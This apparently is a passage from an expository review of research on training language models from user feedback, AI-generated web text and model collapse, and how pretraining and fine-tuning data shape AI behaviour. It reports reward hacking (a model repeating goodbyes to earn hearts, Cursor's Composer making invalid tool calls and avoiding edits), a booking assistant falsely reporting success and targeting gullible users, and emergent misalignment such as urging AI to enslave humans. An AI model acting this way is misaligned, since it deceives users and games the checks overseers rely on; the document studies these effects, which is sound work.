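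| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model learned to exploit this correlation, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. The heart predictor also penalised some appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

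Average results can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because the users could not see the error. In simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often detected no change. Another language model played the users, and their descriptions contained hints about how gullible they were. The experiment therefore shows that such targeting is possible, but not how common it would be among real people.

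### A coding model updated every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, trains on user responses much faster. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the next change to a program as someone types. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

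$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, and most of the benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

The method needs users' responses to the current model's suggestions. Responses collected before an update are to the previous model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect the data to improve that version.

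In March 2026, Cursor described the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits whole programs. In each cycle, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before release. A cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measured changes were:

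| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest, and Cursor published them without sample sizes or margins of error. But they come from real work, and the first measure is harder to raise by flattering users than thumbs-up ratings are.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded every example in which the model had written an invalid tool call. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid call removes the example from training and so carries no penalty. Training made real attempts at hard tasks less likely but never penalised invalid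 calls, so the model began to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. By discarding these examples, Cursor had in effect selected its training data by outcome. It fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as failures.

Another problem came from a reward that depended partly on the quality of the model's edits. Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor had intentionally produced similar caution in Tab with a reward of 0 for making no suggestion. But Composer's incentive to avoid risky edits never reversed, and the share of its responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

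### Does live use expose cheating?

Cursor argues for live training because a simulation can reproduce a computer fairly well but not the person using it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, added that a model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake and then behaves differently. Training on real work avoids both problems. *Position* (2026) argues more broadly that systems that receive feedback after release should keep learning from it, because otherwise they will continue to perform below their potential.

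The argument is sound about the setting, but the data still come only from Cursor's current users and the actions its current model takes. Other programmers might respond differently.

Cursor also argues that cheating is harder to get away with in live use. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't done. As Cursor says, this is true only if the reward reflects what users want. When the model asked clarifying questions instead of making edits, the reward didn't register the inconvenience to users, so editing kept declining until engineers noticed. The A/B test of GPT-4o is a stronger counterexample, because the users' own responses supported the faulty model.

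Programming suits this kind of learning because users often find out quickly whether code runs. Cursor says it usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit. However, an edit with a security flaw that nobody notices for months would still count as a success. Cursor also still trains its models in simulation. It used 25 times as many artificial tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, and found unexpected cheating there too. A developer who uses both live use and simulation can compare the results. If a model improves in simulation but not in live use, it has probably learned something specific to the simulation.

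### Learning from what users write

Users' next messages contain more information than a heart or a thumb. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to train on them without asking anyone for a rating. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model writes a full sentence, and the user complains. The method shows the model the complaint along with the original question and recalculates the probability of each token in its first answer. For token $y_i$ in an answer to conversation $x$, followed by the user's message $o$, the training signal is

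$$A_i = \ln\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the answer. "Yes" becomes more likely once the model has seen the complaint, so training reinforces it. The superfluous words become less likely, and training discourages them.

The researchers applied this to 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B, an open model, improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on a test of general answers and from 83.9 to 85.0 on following instructions, with no loss on the other tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on the first test but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts.

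Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had less success with similar conversations. They had a stronger model rewrite answers in response to users' complaints, then trained a model on the rewrites. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a model for doing something it should have refused. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would reinforce those answers too.

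The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues depends on how the model reacts to an objection, not on praise. If a user wrongly insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model defers to the user, the formula will lower the probability of "Canberra" the next time someone asks.

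## What happens when AI output becomes training data?

AI-written text enters training data in two ways. People publish it on the web, usually without a label, and crawlers collect it. Developers also generate it for training, partly because the stock of human text is limited. They can choose the sources of the text they generate, check it and control its share of the data, but they often don't know which web pages a model wrote.

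### How much of the web contains AI text

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI had generated or edited text on 23.6% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls, starting in January 2019. For each crawl, they ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the domains that link to a site, and divided them into six tiers. They took all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier and a random sample from each other tier, then drew pages at random within each domain. They then weighted the results to match the whole crawl. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text because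 detectors are unreliable on short passages.

The study used two detectors. It ran Open Pangram, a language model trained on labelled human and AI text, on every page. It ran Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, only on pages with some English.

Both detectors make many mistakes. Very little AI text was online before 2022, so the researchers treated flags on earlier pages as mostly false alarms. Among those earlier pages, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the ones in English only and 28.5% of the ones that combined English with another language. On labelled test sets, it detected 72% of fully AI-generated English texts but only 36% of AI texts in other languages.

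If a detector flags a fraction $s$ of AI pages, a fraction $f$ of human pages and a fraction $q$ of all pages, the true share of AI pages is

$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With $s = 0.72$ and $f = 0.045$, a detector that flags 21% of pages implies a true share of about 24%. The researchers' statistical model makes a correction of this kind for different languages, page lengths and types of site, and includes the uncertainty about the error rates. Its estimates for August 2026 were:

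| Kind of page | Share with AI text |
| --- | --- |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Best-linked tier of domains | 11.6% |
| Least-linked tier of domains | 27.5% |

People are likely to see AI text less often than its share of pages suggests. Over the whole period, the best-linked tier held about 4% of the pages but 30% of total PageRank, which approximates the share of time a person following links at random would spend there. If that division still holds, the figures for the tiers imply that such a person would find AI text on roughly 16% to 21% of the pages they visit.

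The overall figure depends on the assumption that the detectors' accuracy changed only once, after 2021. Without an assumption of this kind, a rise in flags could mean either more AI text or more false alarms. Other versions of the model that kept this assumption gave 22.3% to 24.2%. In a small trial that let accuracy keep changing, the estimate for the latest crawls fell to between 9% and 22%. The ranking of the tiers was more robust, and the least-linked sites always had the most AI text.

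Filters can make the share of AI output higher or lower in a finished training set than on the web. A quality filter may favour pages that AI has polished, like the Wikipedia-style rewrites that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested.

### Why copies of copies lose variety

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones. Even a model with only two parameters, a mean and a variance, can collapse. Suppose a program draws 100 values from a normal distribution and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make those values most probable. It then draws 100 values from the fitted distribution, fits again, and repeats.

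The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this average is slightly too small. For 100 draws, the expected variance shrinks by 1% in each generation:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{t+1}^2\big] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\right)\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_t^2\big]$$

After 100 generations, the variance averaged over many repetitions is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs with a large variance raise this average, and the median run keeps only about 13%. The distribution's mean also drifts, since nothing corrects it, and typically ends up about 0.8 original standard deviations from where it started.

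Rare values decline the most. Initially, about 1 value in 22 is more than two standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean doesn't change, only about 1 in 1,000 is more than two of the original standard deviations away. A larger sample slows the decline. With 10,000 draws per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations is still 99% of the original.

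Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) gave the first well-known demonstration that language models can get worse when trained on other models' output. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for that text, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. The models became worse at predicting real articles, and later generations wrote repetitive nonsense. The decline was much smaller when every generation also trained on 10% of the original articles. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes how rare patterns fade first in such experiments, while average performance can still look stable.

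In the normal distribution example, the only error comes from sampling. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes two further sources of error in real models: a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best parameters.

The way developers generate the text also matters. Lowering a setting called temperature makes likely words even more likely. For example, if a model gives one word a probability of 90% and another 10%, a temperature of 0.3 reduces the second word's share to 0.07%. A model trained on this text then learns that the second word is almost never used.

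### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

In these examples, new data largely or completely replaces the old, but on the web, many old pages stay online when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories, and had each model write an equally large set of new stories. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far.

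Replacing the stories raised the loss on held-out stories with every generation, and faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. By the eighth generation, one model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the loss stayed the same or fell. The larger amount of data was not the only reason, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when a growing number of new stories replaced the old ones.

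GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment tested whether models preserve a starting distribution, not whether they preserve human writing. Accumulation worked less well with pictures of faces, where the error rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

The normal distribution shows why keeping old data helps. In generation $t$, the 100 new draws are only $1/t$ of the accumulated data, so they move its mean only $1/t$ as far. The variance lost depends on the square of that movement, so the expected loss is $1/(100t^2)$ instead of $1/100$. The sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65, which limits the total loss to less than 2%. The expected variance under several schemes, as a share of the original, is:

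| Data for each new fit | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 draws from the last fit | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Draws from the last fit, 100 more each time | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| 90 draws from the last fit and 10 new real values | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| All earlier values and 100 draws from the last fit | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression: the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces the old, but stays within a fixed limit if the data accumulates. Ott proved that collapse in such simple models is almost certain, not just something that happens on average, unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data is kept.

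### An error that more data cannot remove

An error can stay below a limit and still be larger than it would be with real data alone. Suppose real examples follow the line $y = 2x$ plus some noise, while synthetic examples over the same inputs follow $y = 3x$. If synthetic examples make up a share $p$ of a very large data set, the best-fitting line has a slope of $2 + p$. With 1% synthetic data, the slope is 2.01, a squared error of 0.0001.

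If the noise and the inputs both have variance 1, the squared error from having only $n$ examples is about $1/n$, or 0.0001 at 10,000 examples. Beyond that point, the synthetic 1% causes most of the error, and more data with the same mixture will not remove the error it causes.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved in *Strong Model Collapse* that, for linear regression with many inputs, training on a mix of real and synthetic data can add error that more data doesn't remove. If a fraction $p$ of the data is synthetic, the extra error approaches $p^2$ times a measure of how far the synthetic relation between inputs and outputs is from the real one as the data grows. They conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. They also found that the mismatch can increase error more in larger models, although this reverses once a model is large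 enough for its data.

Because the synthetic share is squared, a small amount of synthetic data causes a very small error. At 1%, the error floor is one ten-thousandth of the error of a model trained only on synthetic data. At 24%, it is about 6% of that error. The claim about 1% therefore concerns how far a model can eventually improve, and does not predict that today's models will visibly break down.

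The two groups also define collapse differently. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses if its error grows without limit over the generations. Dohmatob and colleagues say it has collapsed if its error stops falling as the data grows. A model whose error levels off above zero has collapsed by the second, stricter definition but not by the first, so both theorems can be true of the same model.

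The floor depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the synthetic data stays wrong by the same amount however large the training set becomes. If developers use the growing data to train better generators, the mismatch may shrink, and the floor would fall with it. The second is that the model cannot tell real examples from synthetic ones. A large language model might recognise AI text by its style and learn its patterns separately, as the models of Mohri and colleagues seemed to do with shuffled pages, but it could not do this if the AI text looked exactly like human writing.

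### Fresh text and models that learn from each other

*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) tested more realistic mixtures of real and synthetic data by repeatedly retraining a GPT-2 language model. When trained only on synthetic documents, the model became much worse at predicting real text, even though the number of documents grew each round. It improved from round to round when each round combined a fixed number of fresh real documents with a growing number of synthetic ones, although the share of real text kept falling.

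Developers also train on text from other companies' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. They count a model as collapsed if it ends up much worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. Some simple cases are:

```
human text            → model A → model B    error stays limited
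model C               → model C              collapses
human text + model C  → model D              collapses
```

Model B can train entirely on model A's synthetic text without collapsing because model A keeps training on human text. Model D collapses even though it trains on human text in every round, because it also trains on model C's output, whose errors keep growing. The proofs cover linear regression and a broader family of statistical models, and they assume that each model's data sources stay the same. Large language models are more complicated, but their developers do keep training them on human text, as happens with model A. Runaway collapse therefore seems unlikely as long as they continue, though rare material could still gradually be lost.

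Crawls from before 2022 are a dependable source of human text, but they are going out of date. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) screens newer collections for AI text by combining measures of vocabulary, rare phrases and how much several small language models disagree about the text's predictability. In the paper's small fine-tuning test, AI text did not lower accuracy, so the test could not show that removing it would help. Removing more than the contaminated share risked discarding useful human text.

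### Rewriting pages and writing new ones

Developers who deliberately generate training text mainly use two methods. In the first, a language model rewrites an existing web page, for example as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. In the second, the model writes a new document from a short prompt, for example a textbook chapter based on a few keywords. A rewritten page can keep the original's facts, but most of the facts in a generated textbook have to come from the model.

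Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared the methods by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote all the synthetic text for the main comparison, and the human text was unfiltered English from Common Crawl. They measured loss on 14 collections of English text and on a set of Wikipedia articles. For models with 1 billion parameters, the results compared with web text alone were:

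| Synthetic text | All of the data | Two-thirds | One-third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten pages | No clear advantage | Better | Better |
| Textbooks | Clearly worse | Worse | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

Models with large data budgets reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%, and high shares hurt larger models more. Generators with more than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text, possibly because most of the useful information comes from the original page rather than the model that rewrites it.

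Some of the speedup may come from cleaning up raw web pages, since Mizrahi and colleagues used a good filter to cut the computing needed by a factor of five. The tests also excluded mathematics and code. Kang and colleagues note that the developers of Microsoft's Phi models credit textbook-style data with better reasoning, while acknowledging that it can weaken a model's grasp of facts. A test on ordinary English would probably miss much of the gain in reasoning.

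Qin and colleagues were much less optimistic about rewriting. They made up to 16 paraphrases of each document and trained models on the paraphrases together with the originals. They then estimated how much fresh text the paraphrases could replace, using the scaling law they had also fitted to repeated text. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that an unlimited supply of repeats or paraphrases is worth at most this many times the original text:

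| Parameters | Limit for exact repeats | Limit for paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 100 million | 8 | 7 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |

Paraphrasing helps the smallest of these models far more than repetition does, but for the largest, all possible paraphrases together are worth less than one extra copy of fresh text. The law predicts that paraphrasing would bring almost no benefit to models with 7 billion parameters, but that is an extrapolation, since the largest model tested was less than a tenth of that size.

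Differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Qin and colleagues started from a curated collection and tested on held-out documents from the same collection, so there was little to gain from cleaning up the style. Their model also trained on the original version of every paraphrased document. Kang and colleagues started from raw web text and tested on more polished sources, and their model may have trained on some pages only in rewritten form. Rewriting therefore seems most useful for poor pages that a filter would discard. It is a weak substitute for new documents when the originals are already good.

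### How checking and selection add information

A model's output depends on its training data, its prompt and random choices. If the prompt contains nothing new, the output can't contain more information about the world than the training data did. But the output may be easier to learn from than the original data. A question-and-answer version of a physics page, for instance, trains a model on the kind of task it will later be given.

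The process needs a source outside the model to add new information. That source can be a web page in the prompt, a check on the answers, or a stronger model, although training on a stronger model's output can also pass on its other traits. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of mathematics problems, and a program that checks the answers accepts every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones. About 98% of the accepted solutions will be right. The program's decisions supply the new information, so the next model can learn from data far more accurate than the model that wrote it. Like a filter for false web pages, the program helps only if it rejects a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

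According to Myakala and colleagues, earlier research found that reinforcement on synthetic data can restore the usual gains from scale when a reliable check is available. Computers can check many programs and proofs, but there is no equally simple test for whether a history essay is accurate. People can help there, since those who publish AI text often discard bad drafts and correct mistakes. AI text on the web may therefore be better than raw model output. But people also choose text to suit their tastes, and if they all prefer the same style, the text will lose variety.

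Even a perfect check can distort the data. Suppose a model tries equal numbers of easy and hard problems, once each, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. About 95% of the accepted solutions will then be to easy problems. This is selection on outcomes, as with the restaurant reviews, but here developers know how many attempts failed, so they can restore the balance by having the model make 18 times as many attempts at the hard problems.

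## Does training data shape how a model behaves as well as what it knows?

Training on user ratings made GPT-4o flatter people, but that happened in post-training, which is meant to change behaviour. Pretraining only teaches a model to predict text, though some of that text describes how AI systems behave. If a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant", the model has to predict what an AI assistant would write next, based partly on news reports, essays and science fiction about AI. Stories in which a machine deceives its makers might therefore make a deceptive reply more likely.

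### Adding text about good and bad AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model received ordinary text, mostly from the web. Another received the same text without the documents that matched a blocklist of AI terms, about 9% of the total. Two more received the ordinary text plus AI-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents, for example by deceiving its developers, and well in the other's.

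The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503.

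| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | With matching documents, after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that stories about bad AI make a model worse. Guessing would score 50%, so the first model was already close to chance. The researchers asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would also score 50%. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to choose by position. A variant of the experiment gives better evidence, because the score rose to 74% when the researchers added stories about bad AI only in a final 1 billion tokens of training.

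The fall to 9% is more convincing because it is far from chance and extends to questions without matching documents. But the effect may be narrow. The documents that worked were about the same kinds of dilemma as the questions, while public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion lowered the score much less. The documents about good AI also hardly changed the results of a general personality test.

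All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million sample conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained with added documents about good AI shrank from 36 points to 22, partly because the second model became slightly worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that the post-training data was a poor match, since its safety examples covered toxic and dangerous requests more than deception or power-seeking. The added documents also slightly lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability, from 49% with ordinary text to 45% with documents about good AI throughout training.

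### What the score measures

The questions are easy for a stronger model. GPT-5.2 chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The score therefore measures which of two recognisable roles a model associates with an AI assistant, not whether the model can carry out a harmful plan or what it would do halfway through a long task with access to files and tools.

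*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained a model that learned to exploit flaws in its reward, as Cursor's Composer did with invalid tool calls. The model then misbehaved more widely. Standard post-training made it behave safely on prompts that resembled a chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A low rate of misbehaviour on short questions is therefore only limited evidence that a model will behave safely in real use.

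### Why insecure code can teach more than coding

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that a small, specialised data set could change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained the finished model further, on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws the users had not asked for. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, for example suggesting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

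Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code when the user had requested it for educational purposes, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the change.

A simple calculation shows how the request could matter. Suppose that 1 writer in 1,000 in the pretraining text wants to harm the reader. A malicious writer slips an unrequested flaw into a program half the time, and an ordinary writer does so 5% of the time. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that its writer is malicious by ten:

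$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid k \text{ flawed programs})}{P(\text{ordinary} \mid k \text{ flawed programs})} = \frac{1}{999} \times 10^{k}$$

After four such programs by the same writer, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of malice, and malicious writers also give bad advice about other things. But if a teacher asks for a flawed program to use in a security class, both kinds of writer would supply one, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of malice stay at 1 to 999.

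Experiments inside models have found something similar to this calculation, although a neural network does not carry it out explicitly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first extended the result to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. After training on bad car advice, for instance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

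The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which they call the toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed their misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later found that fine-tuning also weakened some patterns, and restoring them could make the models behave well again.

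Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, using a grader that gave higher scores to bad answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so a model seems to need little instruction to become broadly misaligned, probably because it already has the necessary pattern from pretraining. *Follow the Gradient* describes related 2026 research, which concluded that strengthening a general pattern of bad behaviour gives a lower and more stable loss than learning to misbehave on only one task.

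### Which pretraining text supplies the pattern?

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such patterns. They studied four open models that had become misaligned after training on bad medical, legal or security advice. The patterns that could cause the misalignment were most active on stories about villains, accounts of domination and control, and sarcastic or mocking opinion pieces. This suggests what kind of text is involved, but the researchers did not pretrain a new model without that text.

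They did fine-tune models on the documents they found. Models trained on the human-written documents, lightly cleaned and paired with suitable requests, gave misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and the model with that rate was incoherent about a third of the time. GPT-4o mini also wrote new requests and answers using the documents only as inspiration, and models trained on these gave misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, with little incoherence. For Gemma 3, the rate was 10.4% with requests and answers based on these documents and 4.0% with ones based on random web pages. The subject of the documents therefore mattered, but so did the form or wording the AI gave them. Every data set known to cause emergent misalignment through fine-tuning was AI-written, so the risk from ordinary human text may be smaller.

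Emergent misalignment is probably more complicated than the whole model taking on a bad character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuned models on 822 prompts from real chatbot users. The closer the original model's internal activity on a prompt was to its activity on the training examples, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Telling an ordinary model to play an evil character did not produce this relationship. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning predicted where misalignment would appear.

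The form of the data also affected the results. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as programming advice, while keeping the content the same. Such format changes reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In one model, subtracting the internal direction learned from insecure code worsened the misalignment caused by bad medical advice. Different data sets can therefore cause bad behaviour in different ways, and the toxic persona is unlikely to explain every case.

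The measured rates are also uncertain because another language model usually decides which answers are misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports research in which the rate for the same answers changed substantially depending on the judge and threshold. A single percentage also doesn't show how the misaligned answers differ. According to the paper, training on insecure code tends to produce answers in which the model seeks control or violates privacy, while training on bad advice tends to produce directly harmful recommendations.

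### A preference hidden in numbers

AI-written data can pass a trait to another model even when the data has nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 to prefer a certain animal or tree and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the numbers without giving it the instruction. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the first model's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student whose numbers came from a model with no assigned favourite.

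The effect also occurred when the training text was code. In another test, a student model trained on numbers generated by a misaligned model gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The transfer occurred mainly when both models had started as copies of the same model.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that some references to the trait might have remained in the data. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not match them to a trait better than chance. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) gives some further evidence against hidden messages. It replaced the original numbers with ones drawn at random, at the same frequencies as the first numbers the biased model had written. This removed any message in the order of the numbers, but small models kept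 40% to 92% of the transfer, so much of the signal was in how often each number appeared.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how number frequencies could carry a preference for owls. A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, which can be written $h$. The instruction to love owls shifts this list by an average amount

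$$v = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{owl instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a request for more numbers. The shift makes the word "owl" more likely, but it also slightly changes the probabilities of many unrelated tokens. If it makes the number 087 more common, for example, a student has to write 087 more often to fit the data. In a student that starts with the same parameters, shifting its own activity by something close to $v$ achieves this, and it makes the word "owl" more likely too.

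Removing $v$ while the first model was writing its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the shift that the trained students had learned removed more than half of their preference. Students trained on numbers written under a neutral instruction did not learn a similar shift. Different models represent the same idea differently, which would explain why a preference seldom passes between them. For instance, OLMo's version of the shift made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen.

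Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA saves compute during fine-tuning by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a Qwen model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training examples, but in 13% when it began with no instruction, close to the 9% measured before training.

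Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only when they trained small additions to a model, such as LoRA adapters. The effect is therefore real but may be rare when developers train a whole model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how its fine-tuning service trained the GPT-4.1 students, so the original result could come from either kind of training. To avoid the risk, a developer can generate training text with an unrelated model, since a filter for objectionable content will not detect a shift in number frequencies.

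### Does removing bad data help?

Developers can filter out dangerous text as well as text too low in quality to justify the computing needed to train on it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out dangerous text before pretraining to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models. Anyone can retrain such a model, so a safeguard that only teaches it to refuse is easy to undo. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that this filtering significantly reduced knowledge related to biological weapons and other biological risks. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

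Removing a whole area of science from the training data seems to leave a lasting gap, because anyone who wants to restore the knowledge has to teach it to the model again. Casper and colleagues note that filtering narrower scientific topics has been less durable, and that one filter was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to its open-weight model gpt-oss. Even a successful filter limits only what the model learns in training, so a user who finds a dangerous document can still put it in the prompt for the model to read.

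For toxicity, by contrast, Tice and colleagues cite 2025 research by Maini and colleagues and by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which including some toxic text in pretraining ultimately led to safer models. The proposed explanation is that a model needs examples of toxic language to represent it clearly. If such examples are very rare, the model might represent insults with the same internal pattern as slang or anger, so post-training could not weaken one without affecting the others. With more examples, the model can form a separate pattern for toxicity, which post-training can then suppress.

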